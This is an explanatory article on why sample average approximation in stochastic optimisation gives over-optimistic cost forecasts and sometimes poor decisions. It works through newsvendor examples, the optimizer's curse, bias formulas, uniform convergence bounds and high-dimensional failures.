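# Why sample average approximation overfits: the optimizer's curse, overfitting and error maximisation

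## What does sample average approximation do, and what goes wrong?

Sample average approximation (SAA) is a method for making a decision whose cost depends on something uncertain, such as next week's demand or the return on a share. The decision-maker gathers a set of observed or simulated outcomes, calculates each available decision's average cost over that set, and chooses the one with the lowest average. Operations researchers use it constantly, often without naming it. Statisticians call it empirical risk minimisation, and *Robust Sample Average Approximation* (Bertsimas, Gupta and Kallus, 2014) gives ordinary least squares regression as an everyday example.

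On average over possible samples, the lowest cost on the sample understates what the chosen decision will really cost. A separate problem is that the decision is usually worse than the best one available. Bastani (2026), in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, found that 53 of 55 papers sampled from the journal *Management Science* relied on an evaluation method known to produce similarly optimistic forecasts.

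### The problem in symbols

Let x stand for a decision and ξ (the Greek letter xi) for the uncertain quantity. The cost of taking decision x when the outcome turns out to be ξ is h(x, ξ). The outcome follows some probability distribution, and the quantity worth minimising is the average cost under that distribution:

F(x) = E[h(x, ξ)]

This is the **true cost** of x. Write x* for the best decision, the one with the lowest true cost.

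Someone who does not know the distribution cannot compute F. What they have is n samples ξ₁, …, ξₙ, which the standard theory takes to be independent draws from it. SAA puts the average over those samples in place of F:

Fₙ(x) = (1/n) [h(x, ξ₁) + … + h(x, ξₙ)]

This is the **sample cost** of x. Minimising it treats the sample as if it were the whole distribution, with each observation having probability 1/n (*When can we improve on sample average approximation for stochastic optimization?*, 2019). The decision with the lowest sample cost is the **SAA decision**, xₙ.

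Three costs now matter: the sample cost of the choice, Fₙ(xₙ), the true cost of the best decision, F(x*), and the true cost of the choice, F(xₙ). The decision-maker sees only Fₙ(xₙ), and naturally reads it as a forecast. Two differences measure what can go wrong:

- **Optimism** = F(xₙ) − Fₙ(xₙ), the true cost of the chosen decision minus its sample cost. It is the error in the forecast, and it can be negative.
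- **Excess cost** = F(xₙ) − F(x*), the true cost of the chosen decision minus the true cost of the best one. It is also called regret, and it can never be negative, because nothing beats the best decision on true cost.

Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, report that statisticians mostly judge a method by its excess cost, while operations researchers more often look at "out-of-sample disappointment", the amount by which a decision's true cost exceeds its cost on the sample.

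The accuracy of the predicted cost and the quality of the decision should be judged separately. Sutter, Van Parys and Kuhn (2020), in *A General Framework for Optimal Data-Driven Optimization*, point out that adding the same constant to the predicted cost of every decision does not change which decision is chosen. A forecast can therefore be wrong by any amount without making the decision worse, and correcting the forecast by a constant does not improve a poor decision.

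### Simulated samples and historical samples

People use SAA for two quite different jobs, and the formulas above do not reveal which one is in hand.

In simulation, the analyst knows the distribution but cannot work out the averages. *Monte Carlo Sampling-Based Methods for Stochastic Optimization* (Homem-de-Mello and Bayraksan, 2013) gives the standard reason. A model with d independent uncertain quantities, each of which can take only two values, has 2^d possible scenarios, so fifty such quantities give more than a thousand trillion. Nobody can add up the cost over all of them, but a computer can draw a few thousand at random and optimise over those. *Assortment Optimization and the Sample Average Approximation* (2025) uses the method this way to choose which products a shop should offer. The name "sample average approximation" also appears to come from work on simulation, although the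 idea had already circulated as "sample-path optimization" and the "stochastic counterpart method".

With historical data, the distribution is unknown and only the records are available. There may also be fewer usable records than there seem to be. Besbes and Mouchtaki (2021) point out in *How Big Should Your Data Really Be?* that a year of weekly demand for a product gives only tens of samples, and that using older data means assuming the market hasn't changed.

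SAA does the same calculation whether its scenarios come from a simulator or from historical data, and its forecast tends to be too low in both cases. An analyst with a simulator can use more computing time to draw more scenarios until the error is as small as the application requires, but a shopkeeper with 52 weeks of sales can't get more data from the past. Bertsimas and colleagues therefore describe the practical question in simulation as how many samples to draw and how to solve the resulting problem efficiently, and the question with historical data as how to make the best use of a fixed sample.

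Under mild conditions, the lowest sample cost and the SAA decision both converge to the true optimum as n grows. Bertsimas and colleagues attribute the method's popularity to this convergence and to its ease of computation. But convergence offers little assurance when n is fixed and small. Sutter and colleagues warn that when the sample is small relative to the number of uncertain quantities, the SAA decision tends to look excellent on the sample and do badly outside it.

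### A newsvendor with five days of records

The classic small example is the newsvendor problem. A seller must decide how much to stock before knowing the day's demand. Suppose that each unit short costs 3 (a lost sale, say) and each unit left over costs 1. With x units ordered and demand ξ, the day's cost is

h(x, ξ) = 3 × max(ξ − x, 0) + 1 × max(x − ξ, 0)

Suppose also that demand is uniformly distributed between 0 and 100. The seller does not know this, but has five days of records, with demands of 40, 50, 55, 60 and 90.

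A seller who knows that demand is uniform on 0 to 100 would order 75 units. Stocking one more unit saves 3 if demand exceeds the current order and wastes 1 if it does not. The extra unit is therefore worth stocking as long as 3 times the chance of running short exceeds the chance of not running short. The two are equal when the chance that demand stays within the order is 3/(3 + 1), or three quarters, which happens at an order of 75.

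SAA applies the same reasoning to the five records instead of the real distribution. The seller needs the smallest order that covers at least three quarters of the observed demands. An order of 55 covers only three of the five (60 per cent), but an order of 60 covers four (80 per cent), so the seller orders 60. In general, as Besbes and Mouchtaki set out, with n observations SAA picks the one whose rank, counting from the smallest, is three quarters of n, rounded up. Three quarters of five is 3.75, so SAA picks the fourth smallest here.

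On the five recorded days, an order of 60 would have left 20, 10, 5 and 0 units over on the first four and fallen 30 short on the fifth. The leftovers would have cost 35 and the shortage 90, for a total of 125, so the forecast cost is 25 a day.

The true cost of the same order, 60 units, is 42 a day on average. Demand exceeds 60 with probability 0.4, and the average shortfall is then 20 units, so the seller is short by an average of 8 units a day, which costs 24. Demand falls below 60 with probability 0.6, and an average of 30 units are then left over, so the seller has an average of 18 unsold units a day, which cost 18. The same calculation gives 37.5 for the best order, 75.

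| Order | Sample cost | True cost |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 57 | 62 |
| 50 | 35 | 50 |
| 60 (SAA decision) | **25** | 42 |
| 75 (best decision) | 28 | **37.5** |
| 90 | 31 | 42 |

Placed on a line, the three costs fall like this:

```
 sample cost                    true cost  true cost
  of choice                      of best   of choice
      25                           37.5        42
------|-----------------------------|----------|------> cost
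      |<------------ optimism 17 ------------->|
                                    |<-------->|  excess cost 4.5
```

The optimism is 17 and the excess cost is 4.5. A seller who budgets 25 a day will overspend by 17 a day on average, which *Distributional Robustness Bounds Generalization Errors* (2022) describes as a budget crisis. Most of this overspending comes from trusting the forecast of 25, not from ordering badly. Even a seller who knew the distribution perfectly would pay 37.5 a day on average, so better ordering would reduce the overspending by at most 4.5.

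An order of 60 looks cheaper than it really is for two reasons. The first is the luck of these particular days. Four of the five recorded demands lie between 40 and 60, so demand seems far more predictable than it is, and every order in the table looks cheaper on the sample than it really is. The second is that SAA searches all possible orders for the one that suits these five days best, then uses the same five days to estimate its cost. On one of them, the order matches demand exactly and costs nothing. The order that is actually best, 75, costs 28 on the records, 3 more than the SAA decision, so the seller rejects it.

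Small changes to the records show that the forecast and the decision are only loosely connected. If the busiest day had brought a demand of 100 instead of 90, the fourth-smallest demand would still be 60, so the seller would order the same amount, but the forecast would rise from 25 to 31. If instead the 60 had been 80, the order would rise to 80 and the true cost would fall to 38, within half a unit of the best, while the forecast would stay at exactly 25. Changing that single record moves the order by a third. Bertsimas and colleagues consider this sort of instability a more troublesome defect of SAA than its lack of guarantees for small samples.

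### One sample and the average over samples

The three costs typically fall in this order on the line, but the sample cost can land anywhere. The only certainty is that the true cost of the choice never lies to the left of the true cost of the best decision.

Another five days from the same distribution might have demands of 5, 10, 30, 75 and 100. The seller orders the fourth smallest, 75, which is the best possible order, so the excess cost is zero. But the sample cost, which serves as the forecast, is 51, and the true cost is 37.5, so the forecast is 13.5 too high. If the 75 had been a 90, the seller would have ordered 90. The forecast would still have been 51, but the true cost would have been 42, which is 4.5 more than the cost of the best order and 9 less than the forecast.

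Homem-de-Mello and Bayraksan found similarly erratic forecasts in a newsvendor problem where the seller buys at 5, sells at 6 and gets 1 back for each unsold unit. With exponentially distributed demand averaging 10, the best achievable profit is 1.07. In one run of simulated demands, SAA forecast a profit of 1.11 from the first 10 observations, 0.84 from the first 30, 0.98 from the first 90 and 1.06 from the first 270. Three of those four forecasts fell below the best achievable profit. When demand was instead equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 10, the forecast from 30 observations was 2.50, against a best achievable profit of 1.50, although the corresponding order of 3 units was optimal.

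So the claim that SAA is too optimistic concerns averages over repeated samples:

E[Fₙ(xₙ)] ≤ F(x*) ≤ E[F(xₙ)]

The inequality on the right follows from the definition of the best decision. The one on the left holds because an average of minimum costs can never exceed the minimum of the average costs. *Smoothed f-Divergence Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2023) attributes the gap to "the luck of the draw", which is fair, but the minimisation also matters because it selects the decisions that the draw happened to favour. The result shows that the procedure's forecasts are too low on average, but someone with a single sample cannot tell from it whether their own forecast is too low.

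### Three names and one question

Researchers in several fields discovered this behaviour independently and gave it different names. Decision analysts call it the optimizer's curse, after Smith and Winkler (2006). *The optimizer's curse* showed that the option with the best estimate should be expected to fall short of that estimate, even when every estimate is unbiased. Machine learning researchers call it overfitting, which means that a model performs well on its training data and poorly on new data. In finance it is called error maximisation, after the complaint by Michaud (1989), in *The Markowitz Optimization Enigma*, that portfolio optimisers tend to maximise the effects of errors in their inputs.

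Kuhn and colleagues list all of these as names for one phenomenon, the disappointing performance of SAA decisions on new data. A decision can disappoint because it costs more than forecast or because it costs more than some other decision would have, and the newsvendor examples show that either can happen without the other. In any field and under any of these names, the problem may therefore be a wrong forecast, a wrong decision, or both.

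## Why is the smallest sample cost too low, and by how much?

Choose any decision x before seeing the data. SAA takes the lowest sample cost on offer, so whatever sample turns up,

Fₙ(xₙ) ≤ Fₙ(x)

Now average both sides over every sample that might have turned up. The right-hand side becomes F(x), because the observations come from the real distribution, and the sample cost of a fixed decision is therefore correct on average. So

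E[Fₙ(xₙ)] ≤ F(x)

This works for any fixed x, including the best decision, x*. Hence E[Fₙ(xₙ)] ≤ F(x*), which is the claim.

*Monte Carlo Bounding Techniques for Determining Solution Quality in Stochastic Programs* (Mak, Morton and Wood, 1999) gives a two-line proof and notes that it needs few assumptions. The costs must have finite averages, but they need not be smooth or bowl-shaped, and the decisions can be whole numbers. The samples need not be independent, as long as each decision's sample cost is unbiased (correct on average). The inequality is strict whenever some other decision has a chance of costing less than x* on the sample.

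### How selection biases unbiased estimates

The smallest sample cost is biased low even though each decision's sample cost is unbiased. Unbiased means that a given decision's sample cost equals its true cost on average over all samples. But the forecast uses a decision's sample cost only when it is the lowest, which tends to happen on samples that underestimate that decision's true cost.

Suppose a newsvendor decides to order 60 before seeing any records. Over many sets of five days, the sample cost of that order averages 42 a day, which is its true cost. A newsvendor who uses SAA with five days of records orders 60 only when the fourth-smallest demand is 60. Three demands then lie between 0 and 60, on average 30 below the order, and one lies between 60 and 100, on average 20 above it. On average, the leftovers cost 90 and the shortage costs 60, while the day on which demand equals the order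 costs nothing. The sample cost therefore averages 150 over five days, or 30 a day, although the order's true cost is 42 a day.

The same calculation for an order of 75 also gives 30 a day, but the true cost is 37.5. So the forecast is too low on average even when SAA finds the best decision. In this problem, the five-day forecast averages 30 whichever order SAA chooses.

Optimism splits exactly into three amounts:

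F(xₙ) − Fₙ(xₙ) = [F(xₙ) − F(x*)] + [F(x*) − Fₙ(x*)] + [Fₙ(x*) − Fₙ(xₙ)]

For the seller whose records were 40, 50, 55, 60 and 90, this becomes 17 = 4.5 + 9.5 + 3. The 4.5 is the excess cost. The 9.5 is luck, because the best order looked 9.5 cheaper on those five days than it is. The 3 is the apparent saving, the amount by which an order of 60 costs less than an order of 75 on the records.

Luck can be positive or negative, and it averages zero because x* does not depend on the data. Average optimism is therefore the average excess cost plus the average apparent saving, neither of which can be negative. With the demands of 5, 10, 30, 75 and 100, the whole error came from bad luck of 13.5.

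### The average forecast rises with the sample size

With one day of records, the seller orders exactly that day's demand and forecasts a cost of zero. Mak and colleagues compare this to having "inside information", because the SAA decision is fitted only to the scenarios in the sample. In a larger sample, one decision has to suit more scenarios, so the lowest sample cost should rise towards the true optimum.

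Norkin, Pflug and Ruszczynski (1996), in *A Branch and Bound Method for Stochastic Global Optimization*, and Mak and colleagues independently proved that it never falls on average:

E[Fₙ(xₙ)] ≤ E[Fₙ₊₁(xₙ₊₁)] ≤ F(x*)

The proof leaves out each of n + 1 observations in turn, which gives n + 1 smaller samples of size n. Each observation appears in n of them, so a decision's cost on the full sample is the average of its costs on the smaller ones. SAA on the full sample chooses one decision to minimise this average. Choosing the best decision separately for each smaller sample would lower the average or leave it unchanged. Each smaller sample is an ordinary sample of size n, whose lowest cost averages E[Fₙ(xₙ)], so the expected lowest cost on the full sample is at least E[Fₙ(xₙ)].

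In the newsvendor problem, the average forecast is 0 with one record, 16.7 with two, 25 with three, and 30 with four or five.

The theorem covers only the forecast, and the decision itself can get worse with more data. The fourth record improves the average forecast by 5, but the average true cost of the seller's order rises from 45.0 with three records to 50.0 with four, then falls to 45.2 with five. With four records, every order between the third-smallest and the fourth-smallest demand has the same sample cost, and the seller's rule takes the lowest of them, which is usually too small.

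### The size of the gap when there is one clear optimum

Suppose the true cost is smooth around a single best decision x*, and no constraint is binding at x*. Let H be the curvature of the true cost at x*, meaning its second derivative, or its matrix of second derivatives if x* consists of several numbers.

At x* the true cost has zero slope, but the sample cost usually has some slope g. It is the average of n separate slopes, one for each observation, which have mean zero and covariance Σ. The covariance of g is therefore Σ/n. With a reasonably large sample, the sample cost curves about as much as the true cost does, so near x*

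Fₙ(x) ≈ Fₙ(x*) + gᵀ(x − x*) + ½(x − x*)ᵀH(x − x*)

The lowest point of this curve is at xₙ ≈ x* − H⁻¹g, and moving there from x* lowers the sample cost by ½gᵀH⁻¹g. The true cost has no slope at x*, only curvature, so the same move raises the true cost by the same amount, ½gᵀH⁻¹g.

The average of gᵀH⁻¹g is tr(H⁻¹Σ)/n, where tr, the trace, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Hence

E[Fₙ(xₙ)] ≈ F(x*) − tr(H⁻¹Σ)/(2n)

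E[F(xₙ)] ≈ F(x*) + tr(H⁻¹Σ)/(2n)

On average, optimism is about tr(H⁻¹Σ)/n. Half of this is the amount by which the smallest sample cost falls below the true minimum cost, and the other half is the amount by which the chosen decision's true cost exceeds that minimum. In *Optimizer's Information Criterion*, Iyengar, Lam and Wang (2023) prove the formula as a special case of a wider result, which they use to correct forecasts. Their theorem covers costs with a kink, such as the newsvendor's, if the average cost is smooth. It does not apply directly to linear costs, which have no curvature.

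Suppose we want to predict a quantity ξ with mean μ and variance σ², and the cost of predicting x is the squared error (x − ξ)². The best prediction is μ, with a true cost of σ². SAA chooses the sample mean. Its cost on the sample averages σ² − σ²/n, which is why statisticians divide by n − 1 when they estimate a variance. Its true cost averages σ² + σ²/n, so the optimism, the average gap between the two, is 2σ²/n. The formula gives the same answer, since the slope 2(x − ξ) has variance 4σ² and the curvature is 2.

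The error in this example arises because each record moves the sample mean 1/n of the way towards itself, and the seller or statistician then uses the same record to judge that mean. Iyengar and colleagues describe the general bias as the influence of each observation on the decision it helps to evaluate.

In the newsvendor problem, the best order is 75. There, the slope of a day's cost is −3 a quarter of the time and +1 otherwise, so it has mean zero and variance 3. The true cost of an order x is 37.5 + 0.02(x − 75)², so the curvature is 0.04. The variance divided by the curvature is 3/0.04 = 75, so average optimism should be about 75/n.

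| Records | Average sample cost | Best cost | Average true cost | Average optimism | 75/n |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 30.0 | 37.5 | 45.2 | 15.24 | 15.00 |
| 21 | 35.7 | 37.5 | 39.3 | 3.61 | 3.57 |
| 101 | 37.1 | 37.5 | 37.9 | 0.74 | 0.74 |

The approximation is good even at five records, which is better than a large-sample formula has any right to be. (The optimism column uses unrounded costs.)

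The bias can be small compared with the random scatter in forecasts. A forecast from 101 records is on average 0.4 below the best achievable cost, but individual forecasts have a standard deviation of about 2.2. Shapiro's *Monte Carlo Sampling Approach to Stochastic Programming* (2003) shows that, when there is a single optimum, the scatter shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, as it would for a decision fixed in advance. In a smooth problem, the bias shrinks faster, in proportion to 1/n, so with a large sample most of the error in any one forecast is random.

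### When several decisions are equally good

The trace formula breaks down when the true cost is flat between different decisions. Suppose there are K options with exactly the same true cost, and their sample costs have independent normal errors with the same standard deviation. SAA picks the option with the most flattering error. On average, that error is the following number of standard deviations:

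| Equally good options | Expected size of the most flattering error |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 |
| 3 | 0.85 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 2.51 |

In this example, every option has a true average cost of 100 a day, daily costs have a standard deviation of 20, and the sample covers 25 days. Each estimate therefore has a standard error of 20/√25 = 4. The lowest estimate will be 93.8 on average with ten options, and about 90 with a hundred. The excess cost is zero because all the options are equally good. The optimism is therefore all forecast error, and the equal split found in the smooth case does not apply.

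The bias here is proportional to the standard error, so it falls as 1/√n. Quadrupling the sample halves the bias, whereas in a smooth problem with one optimum it would cut the bias to a quarter. Shapiro shows that the 1/√n rate holds more generally when a problem has several optimal decisions. The bias multiplied by √n then approaches the expected maximum of a set of possibly correlated normal errors, one for each optimal decision.

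Exact ties are rare in practice, but a near-tie behaves like a tie until the sample is large enough to tell the options apart. For example, suppose two options cost 100 and 101 on average, again with independent daily standard deviations of 20. The table shows how far the lower sample cost falls below 100 on average.

| Days in sample | Both options cost 100 | Options cost 100 and 101 |
|---|---|---|
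| 25 | 2.26 | 1.79 |
| 400 | 0.56 | 0.20 |
| 2,500 | 0.23 | 0.01 |

With 2,500 days of data, SAA almost always picks the cheaper option, and its forecast is nearly as reliable as that for a decision fixed in advance. Kleywegt and Shapiro show that the probability of SAA finding an exactly optimal decision can approach one exponentially fast as the sample grows. Shapiro describes the same behaviour for problems whose cost consists of straight segments that meet in a sharp corner at the optimum. The sample size needed is roughly proportional to the variance of the cost difference between neighbouring decisions, divided by the square of the average difference. Doubling the gap between the two options above would therefore cut the number of days needed to about a quarter.

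Shapiro warns that the bias can be large when many decisions have costs close to the optimum, as is often the case in large problems. The experiments in *Bias Reduction in Sample-Based Optimization* (2021) support this warning. In many cases of interest, the bias shrank slowly and could still be significant in large samples.

### What makes the gap larger or smaller

More noise increases the bias. Doubling the standard deviation of the costs doubles the bias among tied options. In the smooth case, doubling the standard deviation of the slopes multiplies the bias by four, because the bias scales with Σ, which is a variance.

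Halving the curvature of the cost curve doubles both the excess cost and the apparent saving. The same noise now moves SAA's decision twice as far from the best one. Excess cost grows with the square of that distance, so this alone would quadruple it, but the flatter curve halves the excess cost at any given distance.

Each additional number to choose adds a direction in which SAA can fit noise. In a correct linear regression model with d coefficients and error variance σ², average optimism is about 2dσ²/n. With 20 coefficients and 100 records, the average squared error is about 0.8σ² on the sample and 1.2σ² on new data, while the true coefficients would average σ² on both. The effect depends on how much noise the extra directions bring, since a direction with little noise or strong curvature adds little to the trace.

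Shapiro notes that the accuracy of a sample average depends on the variance of the cost, not on the number of possible scenarios. Mak and colleagues used samples of 25 scenarios on a vehicle-allocation problem with about 4.5 × 10²⁵ possible scenarios. They needed much larger samples, however, for a telecommunications problem with 89 capacity decisions and 86 random quantities.

More options also increase the bias, but slowly. Going from 10 tied options to 100 adds just under one standard error. Removing options cannot lower the smallest sample cost, so a shorter list that still contains the best decision gives a forecast with less bias. Iyengar and colleagues show that a constraint also lowers the bias when the best decision lies on its boundary, because SAA cannot fit noise in the directions the constraint rules out.

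Errors that all options share do not affect the choice. SAA tests every decision on the same scenarios, so a sample with many easy days lowers all their sample costs. Shapiro shows for two decisions that the more their costs move together, the smaller the variance of the difference between their sample costs. If K options have the same true cost and their errors have a common correlation of 0.75, the bias is half what it would be with independent errors. The shared error still moves the forecast cost up or down by chance.

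A method with less bias can still lead to a worse decision. Iyengar and colleagues compare SAA with a method that first fits a statistical model and then optimises as if the model were true. In their example, an investor chooses how much to hold of two assets with correlated returns, but the model treats the returns as independent. The model-based forecast is less biased than SAA's because the observations shift the model's parameters in directions that affect the cost less. But with unlimited data, SAA would reach the optimal holdings of 0.04 and 0.41, while the model-based method would settle on 0.21 and 0.42, at a true cost about 7 per cent higher.

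### Guarantees that cover every decision at once

The trace formula gives an approximate average. To get a guarantee for a finite sample, people usually use a uniform convergence bound, which limits the error in the sample cost of every available decision at once.

Suppose every decision's sample cost is within D of its true cost. Then the sample cost of the chosen decision is off by at most D, however SAA chose it. The chosen decision's true cost exceeds the best decision's by at most 2D, which can happen when the sample cost is D too low for the chosen decision and D too high for the best one. The bound must hold for all decisions at once, because a guarantee for each decision separately would not cover one picked for its low sample cost.

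For K options whose costs lie between 0 and B, a standard argument runs as follows. For one fixed decision, Hoeffding's inequality puts the chance that the sample cost is too low by more than δ at no more than exp(−2nδ²/B²). The chance that this happens to at least one of the K decisions is at most K times as large. So, with probability at least 1 − α, no sample cost is too low by more than

δ = B √(ln(K/α) / (2n))

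This bound holds for any distribution within the stated range and for any sample size. Adding options raises the required sample size slowly, because K appears only inside a logarithm. At 95 per cent confidence, going from 100 options to 10,000 requires about 60 per cent more data for the same margin. For decisions made up of continuous variables, Shapiro derives a similar bound on the sample size, which grows in proportion to the number of variables.

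The margins are often too wide to use. The newsvendor choosing a whole-number order from 0 to 100 has 101 options, with costs between 0 and 300. With 101 records and 95 per cent confidence, the formula gives a margin of 58, which is more than the cost of the best order. In reality, about 95 per cent of forecasts from 101 records are too low by no more than about 5. Guaranteeing a margin of 5 would take about 13,700 records.

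Much of the bound's slack comes from protecting against things that hardly ever happen. The bound covers an order of zero, which can cost as much as 300 in a day but which SAA would almost never choose. It uses the range of the costs, although their variance is much smaller than that range allows. It also adds up the chances of error for orders of 74, 75 and 76 as if the errors were separate, although they are nearly the same on any given sample.

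More refined bounds use a measure of the complexity of the set of cost functions instead of the number of options. *Smoothed f-Divergence Distributionally Robust Optimization* notes that these bounds can also be loose for a particular problem, and that the complexity may be hard to estimate or even infinite. Shapiro considers his own sample-size estimates too conservative for practical calculation, but values them for showing how the required sample size grows.

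*Non-asymptotic confidence bounds for the optimal value of a stochastic program* (2016) shows that the lowest sample cost can estimate the best achievable cost with an accuracy that hardly depends on the number of dimensions. The theoretical bounds on the quality of the SAA decision are much worse, and on some problems the decisions are as bad as these bounds allow.

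## Is the chosen decision bad, or only its forecast?

When ten options all cost 100 a day, SAA's forecast is 6.2 too low on average, but its choice is as good as any other. A bad decision can also have an unbiased forecast. Suppose one option costs 90 a day and the other nine cost 100, with a standard error of 4 on each estimate as before. A manager who picks an option at random, then looks up its average cost in the records, gets an unbiased forecast because the records played no part in the choice. But on average the random pick costs 9 a day more than the best option.

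| Method | Average forecast | Average true cost | Optimism | Excess cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAA, all ten cost 100 | 93.8 | 100 | 6.2 | 0 |
| SAA, one costs 90 | 89.5 | 91.9 | 2.4 | 1.9 |
| Random pick, one costs 90 | 99 | 99 | 0 | 9 |

Another method chooses better than SAA only if its decisions have lower excess cost, and evidence that SAA's forecasts are too low is not evidence of that. How SAA compares on excess cost depends on the sample size, the number of dimensions and the decision-maker's attitude to risk.

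### Large samples and smooth costs

*On the Impossibility of Statistically Improving Empirical Optimization* (Lam, 2021) gives the best argument for SAA. It proves that in smooth problems with plenty of data, the usual modifications of SAA cannot improve the leading term of its excess cost.

If the decision is a single number and SAA misses the best one by e, the excess cost is about ½He², where H is the curvature as before. With many records, e is approximately normal with mean zero and variance proportional to 1/n, so n times the excess cost approaches a fixed distribution. The mean of that distribution is tr(H⁻¹Σ)/2, as in the trace formula. This gives the leading term of the excess cost, and the remaining terms shrink faster than 1/n.

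Now take a rival method with a tuning parameter λ, such as the weight on a penalty, that reduces to SAA when λ is zero. If the decision responds smoothly to λ, the rival's error is roughly e + s, where s is a fixed shift proportional to λ. Its excess cost is

½H(e + s)² = ½He² + ½Hs² + Hes

The first term is SAA's own excess cost, and the second can only add to it. The third averages zero because e, whatever its size, is as likely to be positive as negative. The rival's cost is therefore higher on average and more variable.

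With 100 records, the newsvendor's order typically misses the best order of 75 by about 4.33 units, at an excess cost of 0.375 a day. If the seller always orders 3 units fewer than SAA recommends, the excess cost falls to 0.035 when SAA's order is 4.33 too high, but rises to 1.075 when it is 4.33 too low. The average of the two is 0.555, which is higher than the 0.375 from following SAA.

If λ shrinks faster than 1/√n, the shift becomes negligible compared with e, so the rival performs like SAA. If λ shrinks more slowly, the shift becomes much larger than e and the rival performs much worse.

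Lam states the result in terms of second-order stochastic dominance, which compares whole distributions instead of averages. SAA's leading term is at least as good as the rival's for anyone who prefers a lower excess cost and does not welcome extra variability in it. Formally, the expected value of u(excess cost) is no higher under SAA for any non-decreasing convex function u. This includes the average excess cost and the average squared excess cost. Lam applies the theorem to penalties, to common forms of distributionally robust optimisation and to Bayesian methods.

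The theorem assumes independent records from one distribution, a fixed number of dimensions, a cost that is curved around the optimum, and a λ that goes to zero as the number of records grows. It allows constraints, provided that those binding at the true optimum also bind at the chosen decision.

It also compares each method only with variants of itself. A seller who knew that demand was uniform from zero to an unknown maximum could estimate that maximum by slightly scaling up the largest record, then order three quarters of the estimate. With 100 records, the average excess cost would be 0.011, compared with 0.375 for SAA. Lam's result for fitted models shows that adding a penalty to such a model won't improve its leading term, but it doesn't show that SAA matches a correct model.

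Gains beyond the leading term are possible but small. Suppose an analyst has 100 records of a quantity with mean 10 and standard deviation 20, and wants to predict it with the least squared error. SAA predicts the sample mean, at an average excess cost of 4. Shrinking that prediction towards zero by 3.8 per cent, the best possible amount, lowers the average to 3.85. With 1,000 records the average is 0.4, and the best shrinkage saves only 0.0016. On any one sample, shrinkage is also something of a gamble. If the mean of the 100 records happens to be 12, it saves 1.6, but if the mean is 8, it costs an extra 1.3. Lam considers gains of this kind negligible in low dimensions. (A model more optimistic than SAA can sometimes achieve them too, so they need not come from caution.)

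Lam also lists settings the theorem does not cover. In some inventory problems with few records, other methods provably do better than SAA. Penalties that favour sparse decisions help in high dimensions, and James–Stein estimation and its relatives help when there are many similar problems to solve. Where the cost is not smooth, SAA's excess cost may shrink only as 1/√n, and a robust method can restore the 1/n rate in certain examples. The title of *Achieving First-Order Statistical Improvements in Data-Driven Optimization* (2026) indicates that others are now looking for gains in the leading term itself.

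### Small samples in the newsvendor problem

A large-sample theorem does not guarantee that SAA will perform well with only 20 demand records. For the newsvendor, Besbes and Mouchtaki calculated SAA's exact worst-case relative regret at every sample size. Relative regret is the average excess cost as a percentage of the best achievable cost, and the worst case is the demand distribution that makes it largest for a given sample size. The figures below are for a seller who loses nine times as much on a unit short as on a unit left over.

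The hardest distributions are very simple, with demand either zero or one fixed amount. Highly variable demand is less of a problem for SAA than one might expect, because it also raises costs for a seller who knows the distribution.

A shop is deciding whether to stock one spare part. Running short costs 9 and having the part left over costs 1, so the part is worth stocking if customers want it on more than one day in ten. With 20 days of records, SAA sets the stock level to the 18th smallest daily demand, so it stocks the part only if at least three of those days had demand. Suppose the true chance of demand is 18 per cent. SAA then leaves the part out about 27 per cent of the time, and doing so costs 1.62 a day on average instead of 0.82. SAA's overall average cost is about 1.04 a day, which is 26.8 per cent above the best possible, and no other demand distribution gives a higher percentage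 at this sample size.

The worst case is 49.3 per cent with 10 records and 8.1 per cent with 100. Besbes and Mouchtaki also derived the rule with the smallest possible worst-case regret. This rule sets the order between two neighbouring records. They also counted how many records each method needs.

| Target for relative regret | SAA, worst case | Optimal rule, worst case | Earlier guarantee for SAA | SAA, uniform demand |
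|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 21 | 14 | 5,088 | 6 |
| 10% | 71 | 50 | 29,762 | 14 |
| 5% | 210 | 161 | over 100,000 | 25 |

A shopkeeper with 52 weeks of independent, comparable records will therefore pay, on average, less than 15 per cent more than the lowest achievable cost, whatever the demand distribution. This guarantee is much stronger than the earlier ones.

More data can make the decision worse, though, as the fourth record did for the newsvendor. Besbes and Mouchtaki's formula gives a worst-case regret of 89 per cent with eight records, 100 per cent with nine and 49.3 per cent with ten. With eight or nine records, SAA orders the largest demand on record, so a single day of demand is enough to make the shop stock the part. If customers hardly ever want it, nine records are more likely than eight to include such a day. With ten records, SAA orders the second-largest demand, so the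 shop stocks the part only if the records include at least two days of demand.

The optimal rule smooths out these jumps. With nine records it cuts SAA's worst-case regret by more than half, but its advantage fades as records accumulate. In large samples both methods' worst-case regret shrinks as 1/√n, with the same constant. This rate is slower than the 1/n in Lam's theorem because Lam keeps the distribution fixed as the sample grows, whereas Besbes and Mouchtaki choose the hardest distribution for each sample size. In the spare-part example, the hardest chance of demand moves closer to one in ten as n grows, so the decision stays hard.

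### High-dimensional problems

SAA can choose much worse decisions when there are many quantities to set. Suppose a firm can invest up to 1 in total, spread over 10,000 projects. Each year, each project independently fails with probability one half, losing the money in it, and otherwise earns 1 per cent. The best decision is to invest nothing. But after ten years of records, about ten of the projects will never have failed, and SAA puts everything into those. The forecast is a gain of 0.01 a year, but the firm loses 0.495 a year on average. The forecast error is therefore 0.505, of which 0.495 is the excess cost of this decision over investing nothing.

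In this example, 20 years of records are probably enough to leave no project with a perfect history, and SAA then invests nothing. *The Dimension Strikes Back with Gradients* (2024) notes that early constructions of this kind likewise needed a number of dimensions exponential in the number of samples.

Feldman (2016), in *Generalization of ERM in Stochastic Convex Optimization*, found problems in which the danger persists at much larger sample sizes. The costs are convex (bowl-shaped, possibly with flat parts) and have limited slope, and the decision is a point in a ball of radius 1 in d dimensions. Feldman proved that at least about d/ε + 1/ε² samples are needed to guarantee that every decision minimising the sample cost has an excess cost below ε. Carmon, Livni and Yehudayoff (2023), in *The Sample Complexity Of ERMs In Stochastic Convex Optimization*, showed that this many samples are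 also enough, up to logarithmic factors.

Other methods, such as stochastic gradient descent, need only about 1/ε² samples on the same problems, however many dimensions there are. Stochastic gradient descent adjusts the decision slightly after each observation and doesn't try to minimise the sample cost exactly. With a million dimensions and ε = 0.1, ignoring constants, SAA needs ten million samples and stochastic gradient descent needs a hundred. SAA can therefore choose a bad decision even when another method could find a good one from the same data.

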